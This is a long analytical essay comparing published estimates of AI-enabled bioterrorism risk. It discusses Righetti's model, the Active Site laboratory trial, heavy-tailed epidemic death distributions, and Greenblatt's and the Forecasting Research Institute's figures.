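Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 makes a stronger claim about skilled teams, that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not reached its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. These statements are compatible with the trial, because a well-resourced team is very different from an undergraduate new to laboratory work. Such a team may also be too large for Righetti's estimate to cover.

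### Turning a trial result into a number in the model

Suppose that an analyst takes the 1.42 at face value and multiplies the laboratory success rates of both novice groups by it. In the earlier hand calculation, science graduates and other adults together accounted for 0.0035 attacks a year, and each attack was worth 0.2 × 2.5 million = 500,000 expected deaths. The added expected deaths are then:

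0.0035 × (1.42 − 1) × 500,000 ≈ 700 a year

Across the credible interval, the same hand calculation gives a range from about 500 fewer deaths to about 2,800 more. For the scenario in which AI helps with laboratory work and planning, it gives about 23,000 more deaths, partly because that scenario also assumes that PhD biologists become more capable and that more people attempt attacks.

The result of this conversion depends heavily on how gains combine across tasks. The 1.42 applies to one task, but an attacker has to complete a chain of them. If the gains were independent, three tasks would give 1.42³, or nearly 2.9. Hong and colleagues' modelled figure for finishing all three core tasks is only 1.32, so multiplying the gains would overstate the benefit they observed.

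An analyst must also choose whether to multiply or add when applying AI's effect to the model. Suppose that in a future trial like this one, success rises from 6.6% to 16.6%. Multiplying by the same factor of 2.5 would raise the model's rate for science graduates from 1% to 2.5%. Adding the same ten percentage points would raise it to 11%, producing more than four times as many attacks from the same data. Righetti adds the points, which is reasonable for a hypothetical trial that tests exactly the task in the model. The Active Site tasks were easier than that, as their higher success rate without AI suggests, so multiplying seems safer for them.

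Neither method fills the largest gap, the trial's lack of experts. PhD biologists account for about two thirds of the attacks in the baseline. Doubling their success rate would add 0.0066 × 500,000 = 3,300 expected deaths a year, more than the top of the range for novices. Chan and colleagues expect specialists in the relevant field to gain mostly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, which may or may not double their success rate. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

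### The sceptical review

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence then available and found little support for the public alarm. It examined four studies of whether LLMs help people plan a biological attack. The most alarming study had students use chatbots but had no comparison group that used only the internet. RAND's study, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's, with 100, each included one, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using an LLM. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but gave too little detail for outsiders to judge it. One contractor took part in three of the four studies.

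Peppin and colleagues' more lasting objection is that an attacker needs not only information but also materials, equipment, hands-on skill and a way to release the agent. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access. They recommend analysing all of these requirements instead of testing models' biological knowledge alone.

The Active Site trial supports them on one point, because models that excelled on written tests made little difference to laboratory work. But the review covered models no later than GPT-4 and Claude 3, and a small study that finds no significant effect may have missed a real one. The later result on computer-based tasks suggests that models now give novices much more help with information than those early studies could detect.

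Righetti's model is in effect the whole-chain analysis that Peppin and colleagues asked for, and it estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year even without AI. Its baseline assumes 89,000 capable people, about three times the figure that Peppin and colleagues quote. Tripling the number of capable people triples the expected deaths, but estimates of how many people would try differ by far more than threefold.

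### How many people would try

Righetti estimates the attempt rate from records of comparable behaviour, starting with past plots that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each plot, Righetti asks whether the plotter would plausibly have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could. About two science graduates in 30 years seem to qualify, which gives roughly 0.01 attempts per million people a year.

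The second comparison is with other rare violence, such as mass shootings, suicides by airline pilots and plots to kill American presidents. Righetti expects attempts to cause an epidemic to be more than ten times rarer than any of these, but suspects that the databases miss many attempts, and settles on the recorded rate of presidential plots, about 0.1 per million. A third approach multiplies the number of people who hold beliefs that might favour mass death by the share of extremists who act violently. Righetti treats the result as a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies. The last approach uses a survey of biosecurity experts and superforecasters, but some answers were so high that Righetti suspects those respondents misread the question.

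The table applies each rate to the model's 20 million science graduates. The last column uses the 100,000 of them whom Righetti counts as capable of an attack without AI, and a figure of 500,000 expected deaths per attack.

| Basis of the estimate | Attempts per million a year | Attempts a year among science graduates | Expected deaths a year from this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist beliefs (lower bound) | 0.00002 to 0.01 | 0.0004 to 0.2 | 1 to 500 |
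| Past plots with unconventional weapons | 0.01 | 0.2 | 500 |
| Plots against US presidents | 0.1 | 2 | 5,000 |
| Survey (upper bound) | 0.01 to 100 | 0.2 to 2,000 | 500 to 5 million |
| Righetti's choice | 0.03 (0.003 to 0.3) | 0.6 (0.06 to 6) | 1,500 (150 to 15,000) |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of five million. Few people would defend either extreme, since 2,000 attempts a year could hardly go unnoticed. But even the two middle comparisons differ by a factor of ten.

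The comparison with presidents is also less reliable than a single number makes it look. Righetti counts about 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. The whole American population since the Second World War comes to nearly 20 billion person-years, which would lower the rate to about 0.002 per million. The published figure makes sense only for a narrower group, such as science graduates, and the plotters may not all have come from that group.

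The history of bioterrorism suggests that the rate of attempts is very low. Biological attacks killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, and none of those deaths came from a deliberate epidemic. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to spread a biological toxin but failed, and it used a chemical weapon to kill 14 people in 1995. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, and hardly any recipients attack anyone. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that "having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon."

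Terrorists have good reasons for this restraint. Most want attention for a cause, and a bomb or an assassination is a much easier way to get it. A contagious disease would also reach the people they claim to fight for, which may be why al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. Terrorists can also be wary of untried methods. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity.

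However, the public record is incomplete. American authorities have no general duty to report plots that local police stop, and some agencies prefer not to publicize them. For one well-known plant poison, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists believed that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the number of public incidents.

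Past rates may also be a poor guide because terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and individuals with no link to a group carried out half of them. Studies of suicides and public shootings suggest that press coverage can inspire imitators, so one widely reported biological attack might prompt others. But Covid-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or the Islamic State, even though it showed the whole world what a virus can do.

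The most important reply is that people may have held back because success looked so unlikely. Righetti compares someone who expects a 1% chance of success from a year's work with someone who expects a 20% chance from three months' work. The first would need 100 years of work per success on average, and the second 15 months. If difficulty deterred people, AI raises both the number who are able to attack and the number who try, but if hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic, AI mainly makes harmless people more capable. We can't tell from past attacks which is true. Batalis counts fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history, which is too few to show whether knowledge was the barrier.

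People are deterred by how hard an attack looks, which may differ from how hard it is. In the Active Site trial, participants without LLMs became more convinced over the eight weeks that an LLM would have helped them, while those who had one became less convinced that it did. Overestimating how much LLMs help could therefore lead more people to attempt attacks before the models are as useful as they believe. Most of the extra attempts would fail, and some would give the police an early warning.

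### Attackers who adapt

An older objection to every model of this kind is that terrorists, unlike storms or failing valves, adapt to what defenders do. The US National Academies raised it in their 2008 review of the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment, and *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) raised it again. An analyst who gives terrorists' choices fixed probabilities leaves out this adaptation.

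Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, and they can choose between a method that works 4% of the time and one that works 2% of the time. All ten choose the first, so on average 0.4 attacks a year succeed. A new safeguard then cuts that method's success rate to 1%. An analyst who assumes that the attackers won't change methods or give up predicts 0.1 successes a year, a fall of three quarters. If they all switch to the other method, the true figure is 0.2, a fall of only half. Adaptation can also help the defender. If nine of the ten give up and one switches, the figure drops to 0.02.

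This objection applies less to Righetti's estimate than to a model meant to rank targets or defences. The estimate covers one kind of attack and is meant to show how dangerous a given level of AI capability would be if nobody added new safeguards. Here the attempt rate can be a single number, provided the analyst re-estimates it for each scenario. Righetti does this by doubling the rate among novices when AI makes success more likely, and suggests that later work could formally link the attempt rate to the chance of success.

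A rough version of that link is possible with the model's own numbers. PhD biologists are 20 times as likely as science graduates to succeed in the laboratory, and Righetti assumes that they are 10 times as likely to try. Science graduates are in turn 20 times as likely to succeed as other adults, and three times as likely to try. If the attempt rate grows as a power k of the success rate, then:

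k = log 10 ÷ log 20 ≈ 0.77, or k = log 3 ÷ log 20 ≈ 0.37

If AI raises science graduates' success rate from 1% to 11%, their attempt rate would rise by a factor of 11^k, which is about 6.3 with the first value of k and 2.4 with the second. Attacks by this group would then become about 70 or 26 times as frequent, compared with 22 times if the attempt rate doubles, as Righetti assumes. The higher figure is probably too high. PhD biologists may be more likely to try partly because they already know that such an attack is possible, and AI that improves a graduate's technique would not by itself provide that knowledge. Doubling still looks like a cautious assumption because both estimated increases are larger.

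The objection is more serious when an analyst uses the model to value a safeguard. Halving one of the six quantities halves the risk only if the other five stay the same. Attackers who meet a new obstacle may look for a way around it, switch to a different weapon or give up, so the analyst has to estimate how many would do each.

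## Why a few enormous epidemics dominate the average

The last quantity in Righetti's model is the average number of deaths once an epidemic has taken off. Historians have recorded hundreds of natural epidemics, so analysts have more data for this than for the attempt rate, but a handful of those epidemics account for most of the deaths. The average therefore depends on how an analyst treats the largest ones and on how much worse a future epidemic could be than any of them.

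### The Pareto distribution and its exponent

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 deaths and the average was 4.9 million, more than 60 times as high. For people's heights, the median and average are nearly equal.

Statisticians often describe such lopsided data with a Pareto distribution, also known as a power law. The chance that a loss exceeds some size x is:

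P(loss > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss the distribution covers and α (alpha) is the exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If m is 10,000 deaths and α is 0.5, an epidemic has a 10% chance of killing more than a million people and a 1% chance of killing more than 100 million.

To see what the exponent does to the average, divide the possible losses into tenfold ranges: 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, 100,000 to a million, and so on. Each step up multiplies the losses by 10 and their probability by 10^−α, so it multiplies their contribution to the average by 10^(1−α). With an exponent of 2, each range contributes a tenth as much as the one below it, and the average settles at 20,000 deaths. With an exponent of exactly 1, every range contributes the same amount, and since the ranges never end, the average is infinite. Below 1 each range contributes more than the last, so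 the average is infinite again. (The economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" about climate catastrophe rests on a similar infinite average.)

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. Its size depends on where the analyst cuts off the distribution. If the exponent is 0.5 and the analyst rules out all losses above a cap, the average is the square root of the product of the minimum, m, and the cap. With a minimum of 10,000 deaths and a cap of 100 million, the average is 1.0 million. With a cap of 1 billion, it is about 3.2 million. The table breaks down the second case.

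| Deaths in the epidemic | Share of epidemics | Contribution to the average | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 68.6% | 22,000 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 21.7% | 69,000 | 2.2% |
| 1 million to 10 million | 6.9% | 217,000 | 6.9% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 2.2% | 686,000 | 21.7% |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 0.7% | 2,169,000 | 68.6% |

About 0.7% of the epidemics account for more than two thirds of the average, while the median epidemic kills only 40,000 people. A historian with records of 50 such epidemics would have a 71% chance of finding none from the bottom row, and would then typically estimate the average at a million deaths or less. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) makes the same point about a Pareto distribution with a tail like that of pandemics. The distribution's true mean is so far out in the tail that an observer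 almost never sees it.

The averages also depend on how the cap is applied. If an analyst counts epidemics that would have exceeded the cap as exactly the size of the cap, instead of ruling them out, the two averages roughly double, to 2.0 million and 6.3 million.

Epidemics plausibly have heavy tails because they grow by multiplication. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, observes that death tolls can follow a power law even when growth rates vary only modestly. A toll that starts at one death and grows by 10% a day reaches about 14,000 after 100 days. At 15% a day it reaches nearly 1.2 million.

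### What the historical record supports

Righetti relies on a fit by Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, leaving out later ones because vaccines and modern treatments had changed how epidemics end. For the 182 with a known duration and death toll, they calculated an intensity, the number of deaths per thousand people in the world per year. The upper part of the intensity distribution follows a power law with an exponent of 0.71. At that exponent, each tenfold range of intensity contributes nearly twice as much to the average as the one below it.

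To estimate how often such epidemics would occur today, Marani and colleagues counted the outbreaks from 2000 to 2019 and assumed that their sizes still follow the older pattern. On that basis, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once every 880 years, and one as intense as Covid-19 once every 129 years. The original paper gave 400 and 59 years, and people still quote those figures, but the journal replaced them in March 2023 with *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. The correction left the exponent unchanged, so it changes how often epidemics should occur but hardly affects their average size, which is the result Righetti uses.

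Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used the same curve to put a price on future pandemics. They needed a cap, and chose the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza: 100 million deaths over three years, or 17.8 per thousand people a year. In today's population that would be about 140 million deaths a year. The loss of life from pandemics then comes to $519 billion a year on average. The same calculation with other caps shows how much depends on the choice:

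| Cap on intensity | Expected loss of life per year | Expected loss of economic output per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half the 1918 estimate | $339 billion | $90 billion |
| The 1918 estimate | $519 billion | $112 billion |
| Twice the 1918 estimate | $640 billion | $114 billion |
| None short of human extinction | $1,283 billion | $118 billion |

Removing the cap multiplies the loss of life by 2.5 but barely changes the loss of output. Glennerster and colleagues estimated, from only five epidemics, that lost output rises with the 0.46 power of intensity, so an epidemic ten times as deadly reduces output by less than three times as much. Dividing 0.71 by 0.46 gives an exponent of about 1.5 for output losses, which is above 1, so their average would be finite even without a cap. The largest epidemics therefore dominate the average when analysts count deaths, as people in this debate mostly do,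 but matter much less when they count lost output.

They call their cap conservative because it may make pandemics look less costly than they are. A low estimate is cautious in an argument for more government spending on vaccines, but it is the less cautious choice when deciding whether a danger is small enough to accept.

Cirillo and Taleb's best estimate corresponds to an exponent of about 0.62, but the exponent could be above 1, since two standard errors either side give a range from about 0.4 to 1.7. Without a cap, the average is infinite at the best estimate but finite if the exponent is above 1. Using the world's population as the cap, they estimate an average of 7 million, compared with 4.9 million in their records.

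Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution fits equally well. In this distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, and the average is finite. He also showed that the records are patchy. Only one epidemic, the Black Death, appears between 735 and 1485, and only two of the 17 smallest epidemics come from the first half of the list. Chroniclers evidently ignored minor epidemics, which inflates the average toll of those recorded.

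Corral's objection is statistically correct, but it gives little reason to expect a smaller average. By the standard formula, the lognormal curve he fitted has a mean of about 26 million deaths, over five times the average in the records. More than half of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are now alive. The lognormal therefore needs a cap on deaths, just as a power law does, and the choice between them matters less than it appears to.

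The next table gives the average death toll for Pareto distributions with a minimum of 10,000 deaths and three different exponents, assuming no epidemic kills more people than the cap.

| Exponent | Average, cap of 100 million | Average, cap of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (Corral's best power law) | 2.3 million | 10.5 million |
| 0.5 (the illustration above) | 1.0 million | 3.2 million |
| 0.71 (Marani and colleagues) | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |

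The published exponents are not strictly comparable, because Corral fitted total deaths and Marani and colleagues fitted deaths per year. Even so, combining two defensible exponents with two defensible caps gives averages that span a thirtyfold range, which is a fair indication of how loosely historical data constrain the average.

### Are natural epidemics a fair guide to deliberate ones?

Righetti compares several ways of turning this literature into an average toll, after assuming that an epidemic lasts two years so that yearly deaths become totals. Most of the averages lie between 1 million and 4.5 million. If Righetti leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. (A third source, confined to the influenza pandemics of the twentieth century, implies about 20 million, and Righetti excludes it from both ranges.)

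Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths is near the middle of the averages that include the largest epidemics. It is the mean of a distribution running from 0.1 million deaths, which Righetti labels "Ebola", to 10 million, somewhat below Covid-19. The label is odd, since Glennerster and colleagues put the 2013–16 Ebola epidemic at 11,325 deaths, but the lower end hardly affects the mean, which depends far more on the upper end. In the scenario where AI helps with laboratory work and planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1.05%. Expected deaths are then about 4,000 a year if the average toll is 0.4 million, and about 47,000 if it is 4.5 million.

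These figures all come from unintended epidemics. Righetti considers them a suitable proxy for deliberate ones, but sees two differences with opposite effects. An attacker may settle for whatever virus is easiest to make, which might not be very deadly. But an attacker is also trying to do harm, so the mildest outcomes are less likely than in nature.

Several reviewers of Righetti's estimate thought that a trained biologist would cause a much worse epidemic than a novice, and one put the difference at a factor of 100 to 1,000. The model assumes that all three groups of attackers cause equally severe epidemics on average. If those reviewers are right, PhD biologists, who carry out two thirds of the baseline attacks, account for more than two thirds of the baseline danger, and AI that mainly helps novices adds less to it than the model implies. Forecasters in a separate survey, especially the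 specialists, thought an attack was far less likely to cause an epidemic with more than 100 million deaths than the historical curve implies. Righetti suggests that such a virus may be very hard to design.

Medicine has also improved since the epidemics in the historical data. Antibiotics now control many of the bacterial diseases that caused them, and vaccines arrive sooner. Modelling that Marani and colleagues cite suggests that without lockdowns and other controls, Covid-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. But the world is also more crowded, people travel faster, and an engineered virus might evade existing vaccines.

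The historical record is probably a reasonable guide to the middle of the distribution for deliberate epidemics, since any contagious disease spreads through the same human contacts. It is a much weaker guide to the tail, where the virus's design and the speed of the response matter most, and the tail accounts for most of the average. The specialists' doubts are a good reason to assign less probability to the tail for viruses already known to science, as Righetti does, but a weaker one if AI makes new viruses easier to design. For that reason, Righetti's virus-discovery scenario raises the top of the range from 10 million deaths to 100 million.

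### Three different figures from one set of assumptions

Righetti's headline estimate for the scenario with help in laboratory work and planning is 14,000 expected deaths a year. But multiplying a 1.05% yearly chance of an epidemic by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000. The figures differ because the simulation mixes two kinds of variation.

Even someone who knew that the yearly chance of an epidemic was exactly 1.05% couldn't tell whether one would happen next year, or how bad it would be. This spread in outcomes is separate from uncertainty about parameters such as the attempt rate. Better evidence can reduce that uncertainty, but epidemics will always differ in size.

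Righetti's range for the attempt rate reflects uncertainty, while the range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths mostly reflects how much epidemics vary. The simulation treats both ranges alike and reports the median of its results. The average toll is 2.5 million, but the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is only 1 million, so a typical run uses a toll well below the average. Using the average toll in every run, and treating only the probabilities as uncertain, would give a median of about 26,000.

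The median of a product need not equal the product of the medians, and multiplying a median by a mean, as here, generally gives neither. This also explains why the earlier hand calculation gave a baseline of 5,000 deaths a year while the simulation gave 2,000. Many point values in Righetti's tables are closer to averages than to medians. For instance, the estimate of 100,000 capable science graduates has a range of 4,000 to 310,000, whose logarithmic midpoint is about 35,000.

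Means are easier to work with. If two quantities are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. Righetti does not report the mean of the simulated results, but a lognormal distribution with the published median and 90% interval gives a rough idea of it. The middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so:

σ = ln(305,000 ÷ 1,200) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 1.7

mean = median × e^(σ²÷2) = 14,000 × e^(σ²÷2) ≈ 60,000 deaths a year

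Here σ (sigma) measures the width of the distribution on a logarithmic scale. A second calculation gives a similar answer. The yearly chance of an epidemic has a median of 1.05% and an interval from 0.15% to 12.75%, which implies a mean of about 2.6%. Multiplying that mean by 2.5 million gives 65,000.

An expected-cost argument should use the mean, just as someone unsure of a probability should act on its average. The mean is the same whether the analyst treats the variation in deaths as spread or as uncertainty, but the median changes from 14,000 to 26,000.

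The choice matters most for the harm AI adds. The same method gives a baseline mean of about 8,000 deaths a year, so the increase is roughly 50,000 a year instead of the 12,000 Righetti gets by subtracting one median from the other. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per death, the added cost would rise from about $100 billion a year to more than $400 billion.

The mean is less stable than the median, however. About half of the mean of 60,000 deaths a year comes from the top 5% of the fitted distribution, where Righetti has the least evidence. In these cases, many people are both able and willing to attack, and the resulting epidemics are large. A reader who finds such combinations implausible can reasonably exclude them. Discarding everything above 305,000 deaths a year lowers the mean to about 33,000, still more than twice the median.

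Righetti warned the reviewers about this problem with an invented example, in which the true average was 1.4 million deaths and most of it came from a 10% chance of 10 million. A lognormal curve drawn through the most likely outcomes gave an average of only 0.4 million. A wider curve gave 2.7 million because its tail extended far past 10 million. Cutting the tail off at 10 million lowered the average to 1.7 million. Righetti advised checking any curve by asking directly how likely the worst case is.

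### Adding up the losses over the years

So far the frequency of epidemics and their size have been separate numbers. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, combine them with a model from the insurance industry, the compound Poisson process. The total loss X over t years is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the number of catastrophes in t years, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate, λ (lambda) per year, and the size of each is independent of the others and of how many there are. The expected loss is then λ × t × the average of Z, which for one year is frequency times average size. The variance is λ × t × the average of Z². Because the losses are squared, the largest ones influence the variance even more than they influence the expected loss.

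If λ is 1% a year and Z follows the earlier Pareto illustration, capped at 1 billion deaths, the expected loss is about 32,000 deaths a year, with a standard deviation of more than 3 million. It would take over 10,000 years of records for the standard error of the observed yearly average to fall to the size of the true average.

Defenders can lower the expected loss in this formula by making attacks either less frequent or less deadly. In the same illustration, a faster medical response that held the worst epidemics to 100 million deaths, and did nothing about the rest, would cut the expected loss by 47%, almost as much as preventing half of all attacks. For natural pandemics, Glennerster and colleagues propose spending $60 billion at once and $5 billion a year on enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months. They estimate that this would be worth over $500 billion more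 than waiting for a pandemic before investing.

Deliberate attacks would probably violate the model's assumptions. Imitators could make attacks come in clusters, or governments could tighten controls after an attack and lower the rate. Clustering alone would not change the expected loss if the long-run rate stayed the same, but it would make the worst years worse. If two epidemics struck together and overwhelmed hospitals, each would kill more people than it would alone, which would also raise the expected loss.

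Carpenter and colleagues emphasise a harder requirement, that the analyst must know the distribution of Z before using the formula. Their simplest example uses an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. If deaths followed an exponential distribution with the same average as the illustration, 3.2 million, the chance that an epidemic kills more than 100 million would be about 2 in 100 trillion, compared with 0.7% in the Pareto case. Both distributions give the same expected loss, so an analyst who knew only that figure could not tell whether an epidemic might kill a tenth of humanity or almost certainly would not.

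Carpenter and colleagues warn against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. One example is treating the 1918 influenza as the upper limit for pandemics. An estimate for deliberate epidemics based only on observed cases would be zero. They propose that one group of people write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, that insurance underwriters separately assign each a probability and a cost, and that both groups repeat the work regularly. A terrorism insurance programme in the United States already asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a radioactive bomb in Atlanta.

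Keeping the two groups separate is sensible because people tend to find a vivid, detailed story more probable than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less probable. In Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model, the procedure produces better estimates than observed history alone, assuming the underwriters' numbers contain real information. For an engineered epidemic, the underwriters would have to draw on much the same specialists and historical records as Righetti did, so the procedure is more likely to reveal possibilities that everyone has missed than to settle how heavy the tail is.

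## The published estimates compared, and why they differ

Righetti calculates that AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year. In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the figure at about 100,000. The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* estimated the probability of a large human-caused epidemic rather than the number of deaths. The median expert expected certain AI capabilities to make such an epidemic five times as likely. The three estimates address different questions, and much of the gap between them disappears when they are adjusted to address the same one.

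### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

Only Greenblatt's estimate is specifically about open weights. It concerns models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use biological weapons. Greenblatt compares a world in which developers publish the weights of such models with one in which nobody does and companies protect their closed models well. He estimates that the first world would have about 100,000 more deaths a year on average, but he thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh those deaths.

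Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figure killed about 30 million people. He thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points gives:

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year

To reach 100,000 from pandemics of this size alone, the chance would have to rise by:

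100,000 ÷ 30,000,000 ≈ 0.33 percentage points a year

That is a lot more than "somewhat more than 0.1%". Greenblatt also mentions that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed and that one attack might inspire others, so the two figures can be reconciled. For example, a rise of 0.13 percentage points in the chance of a Covid-sized pandemic would add 39,000 expected deaths, and a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the chance of a pandemic ten times as deadly would add 60,000. But more than half of the expected deaths would then come from a pandemic far worse than his example.

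Greenblatt does not split the 0.1% into the number of attackers and their chances of success, so critics can't easily locate the step they disagree with. He says his estimate is similar to those of relevant experts, and he knew of unpublished models based on expert surveys. Righetti also used a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute helped run. Any agreement among the three estimates is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

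One commenter compared Greenblatt's figure with the toll of all epidemics. The commenter calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year between 1900 and 2023. That would be about 2.4 million deaths a year in a population of 8.23 billion, and Greenblatt's 100,000 would increase the toll by about 4%.

The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the average of 2.4 million deaths a year depends heavily on the 1918 influenza. Over 124 years, 0.0287% a year adds up to about 3.6% of humanity. If the 1918 influenza killed 50 million of the 1.8 billion people then alive, a common estimate, it accounts for 2.8 of those 3.6 percentage points. Starting the count in 1920 would give an average of about 600,000 deaths a year at today's population, and Greenblatt's 100,000 would increase that by about a sixth. Neither comparison shows whether his estimate is right.

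### What 68 forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. It asked them how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how their answers would change in thirteen scenarios for what large language models could do.

The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in early 2026. Models now outscore specialists on this written test. The generalists gave similar answers.

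The rise of 1.2 percentage points may not be the effect of the capability itself, because a respondent who imagines AI passing the test by early 2026 may infer that AI is advancing quickly in general and raise the forecast for that reason. Another of the experts' answers makes this more plausible. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus, which is slightly lower than for the test result, although this would be a far more dangerous development. The difference may be noise, but the experts clearly did not treat the test as a minor step towards practical skill.

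Respondents also considered two safeguards. One would require the most capable models to stay closed and have protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. The other would legally require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. Closing the weights can account for only part of that fall, because the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.4% figure also assumes jailbreak protection and the screening law.

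Most respondents expected AI to pass the virology test after 2030, but in April 2025 the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team of virologists. The Institute thinks AI had probably also met a second of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not think the risk had risen to 1.5%. Several months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. People may be more impressed by AI passing a test when they imagine it than after they have seen it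 happen. The two panels were different, so the later median doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it is a good reason not to quote the 1.5% as an estimate of today's risk.

After learning the results of the Active Site trial, in which LLMs made little difference to novices, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast for a human-caused outbreak was 0.7%, assuming that 25% of the novices with LLMs succeeded and 5% of those without.

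The forecasts behind these medians vary widely. In the first round of this later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, at least a 200-fold difference. Someone who trusts all the forecasters equally should use the mean of their answers. The mean is at least about 0.33%, even if every answer was as low as the quartiles allow, and a few very high answers could make it much higher. The answers were closer together in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's predictions, so some of the convergence may be imitation.

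### Converting them to one unit

The surveys count epidemics, and expected deaths also depend on how many people each epidemic kills. Every epidemic in the 2025 survey's question kills more than 100,000 people, so the 1.2-point rise implies at least:

0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200 extra expected deaths a year

With Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same rise implies:

0.012 × 2,500,000 = 30,000 extra expected deaths a year

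Righetti's model counts epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people, a lower threshold than the survey's 100,000. This makes little difference, because about 95% of the epidemics in Righetti's range kill more than 100,000.

| Estimate | Rise in yearly chance of an epidemic | Added expected deaths a year, as published or implied | The same at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, AI helps with laboratory work and planning | 0.9 points | 12,000 | 22,500 |
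| Righetti's eleven reviewers | 0.5 points | 6,000 | 12,500 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI matches top virologists on a test | 1.2 points | at least 1,200 | 30,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, half of non-experts can make a virus | 0.95 points | at least 950 | about 24,000 |
| Parry and colleagues, fivefold uplift in a repeat trial | 0.4 points | none given | 10,000 |
| Greenblatt, open weights that help amateurs | 0.1 to 0.33 points, for pandemics like Covid-19 | 100,000 | not comparable |

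The first five rows differ by only a factor of three in the last column, though they assume different levels of capability. Greenblatt's estimate doesn't fit there because his probability refers only to pandemics about as deadly as Covid-19, which are much rarer than epidemics that kill 100,000.

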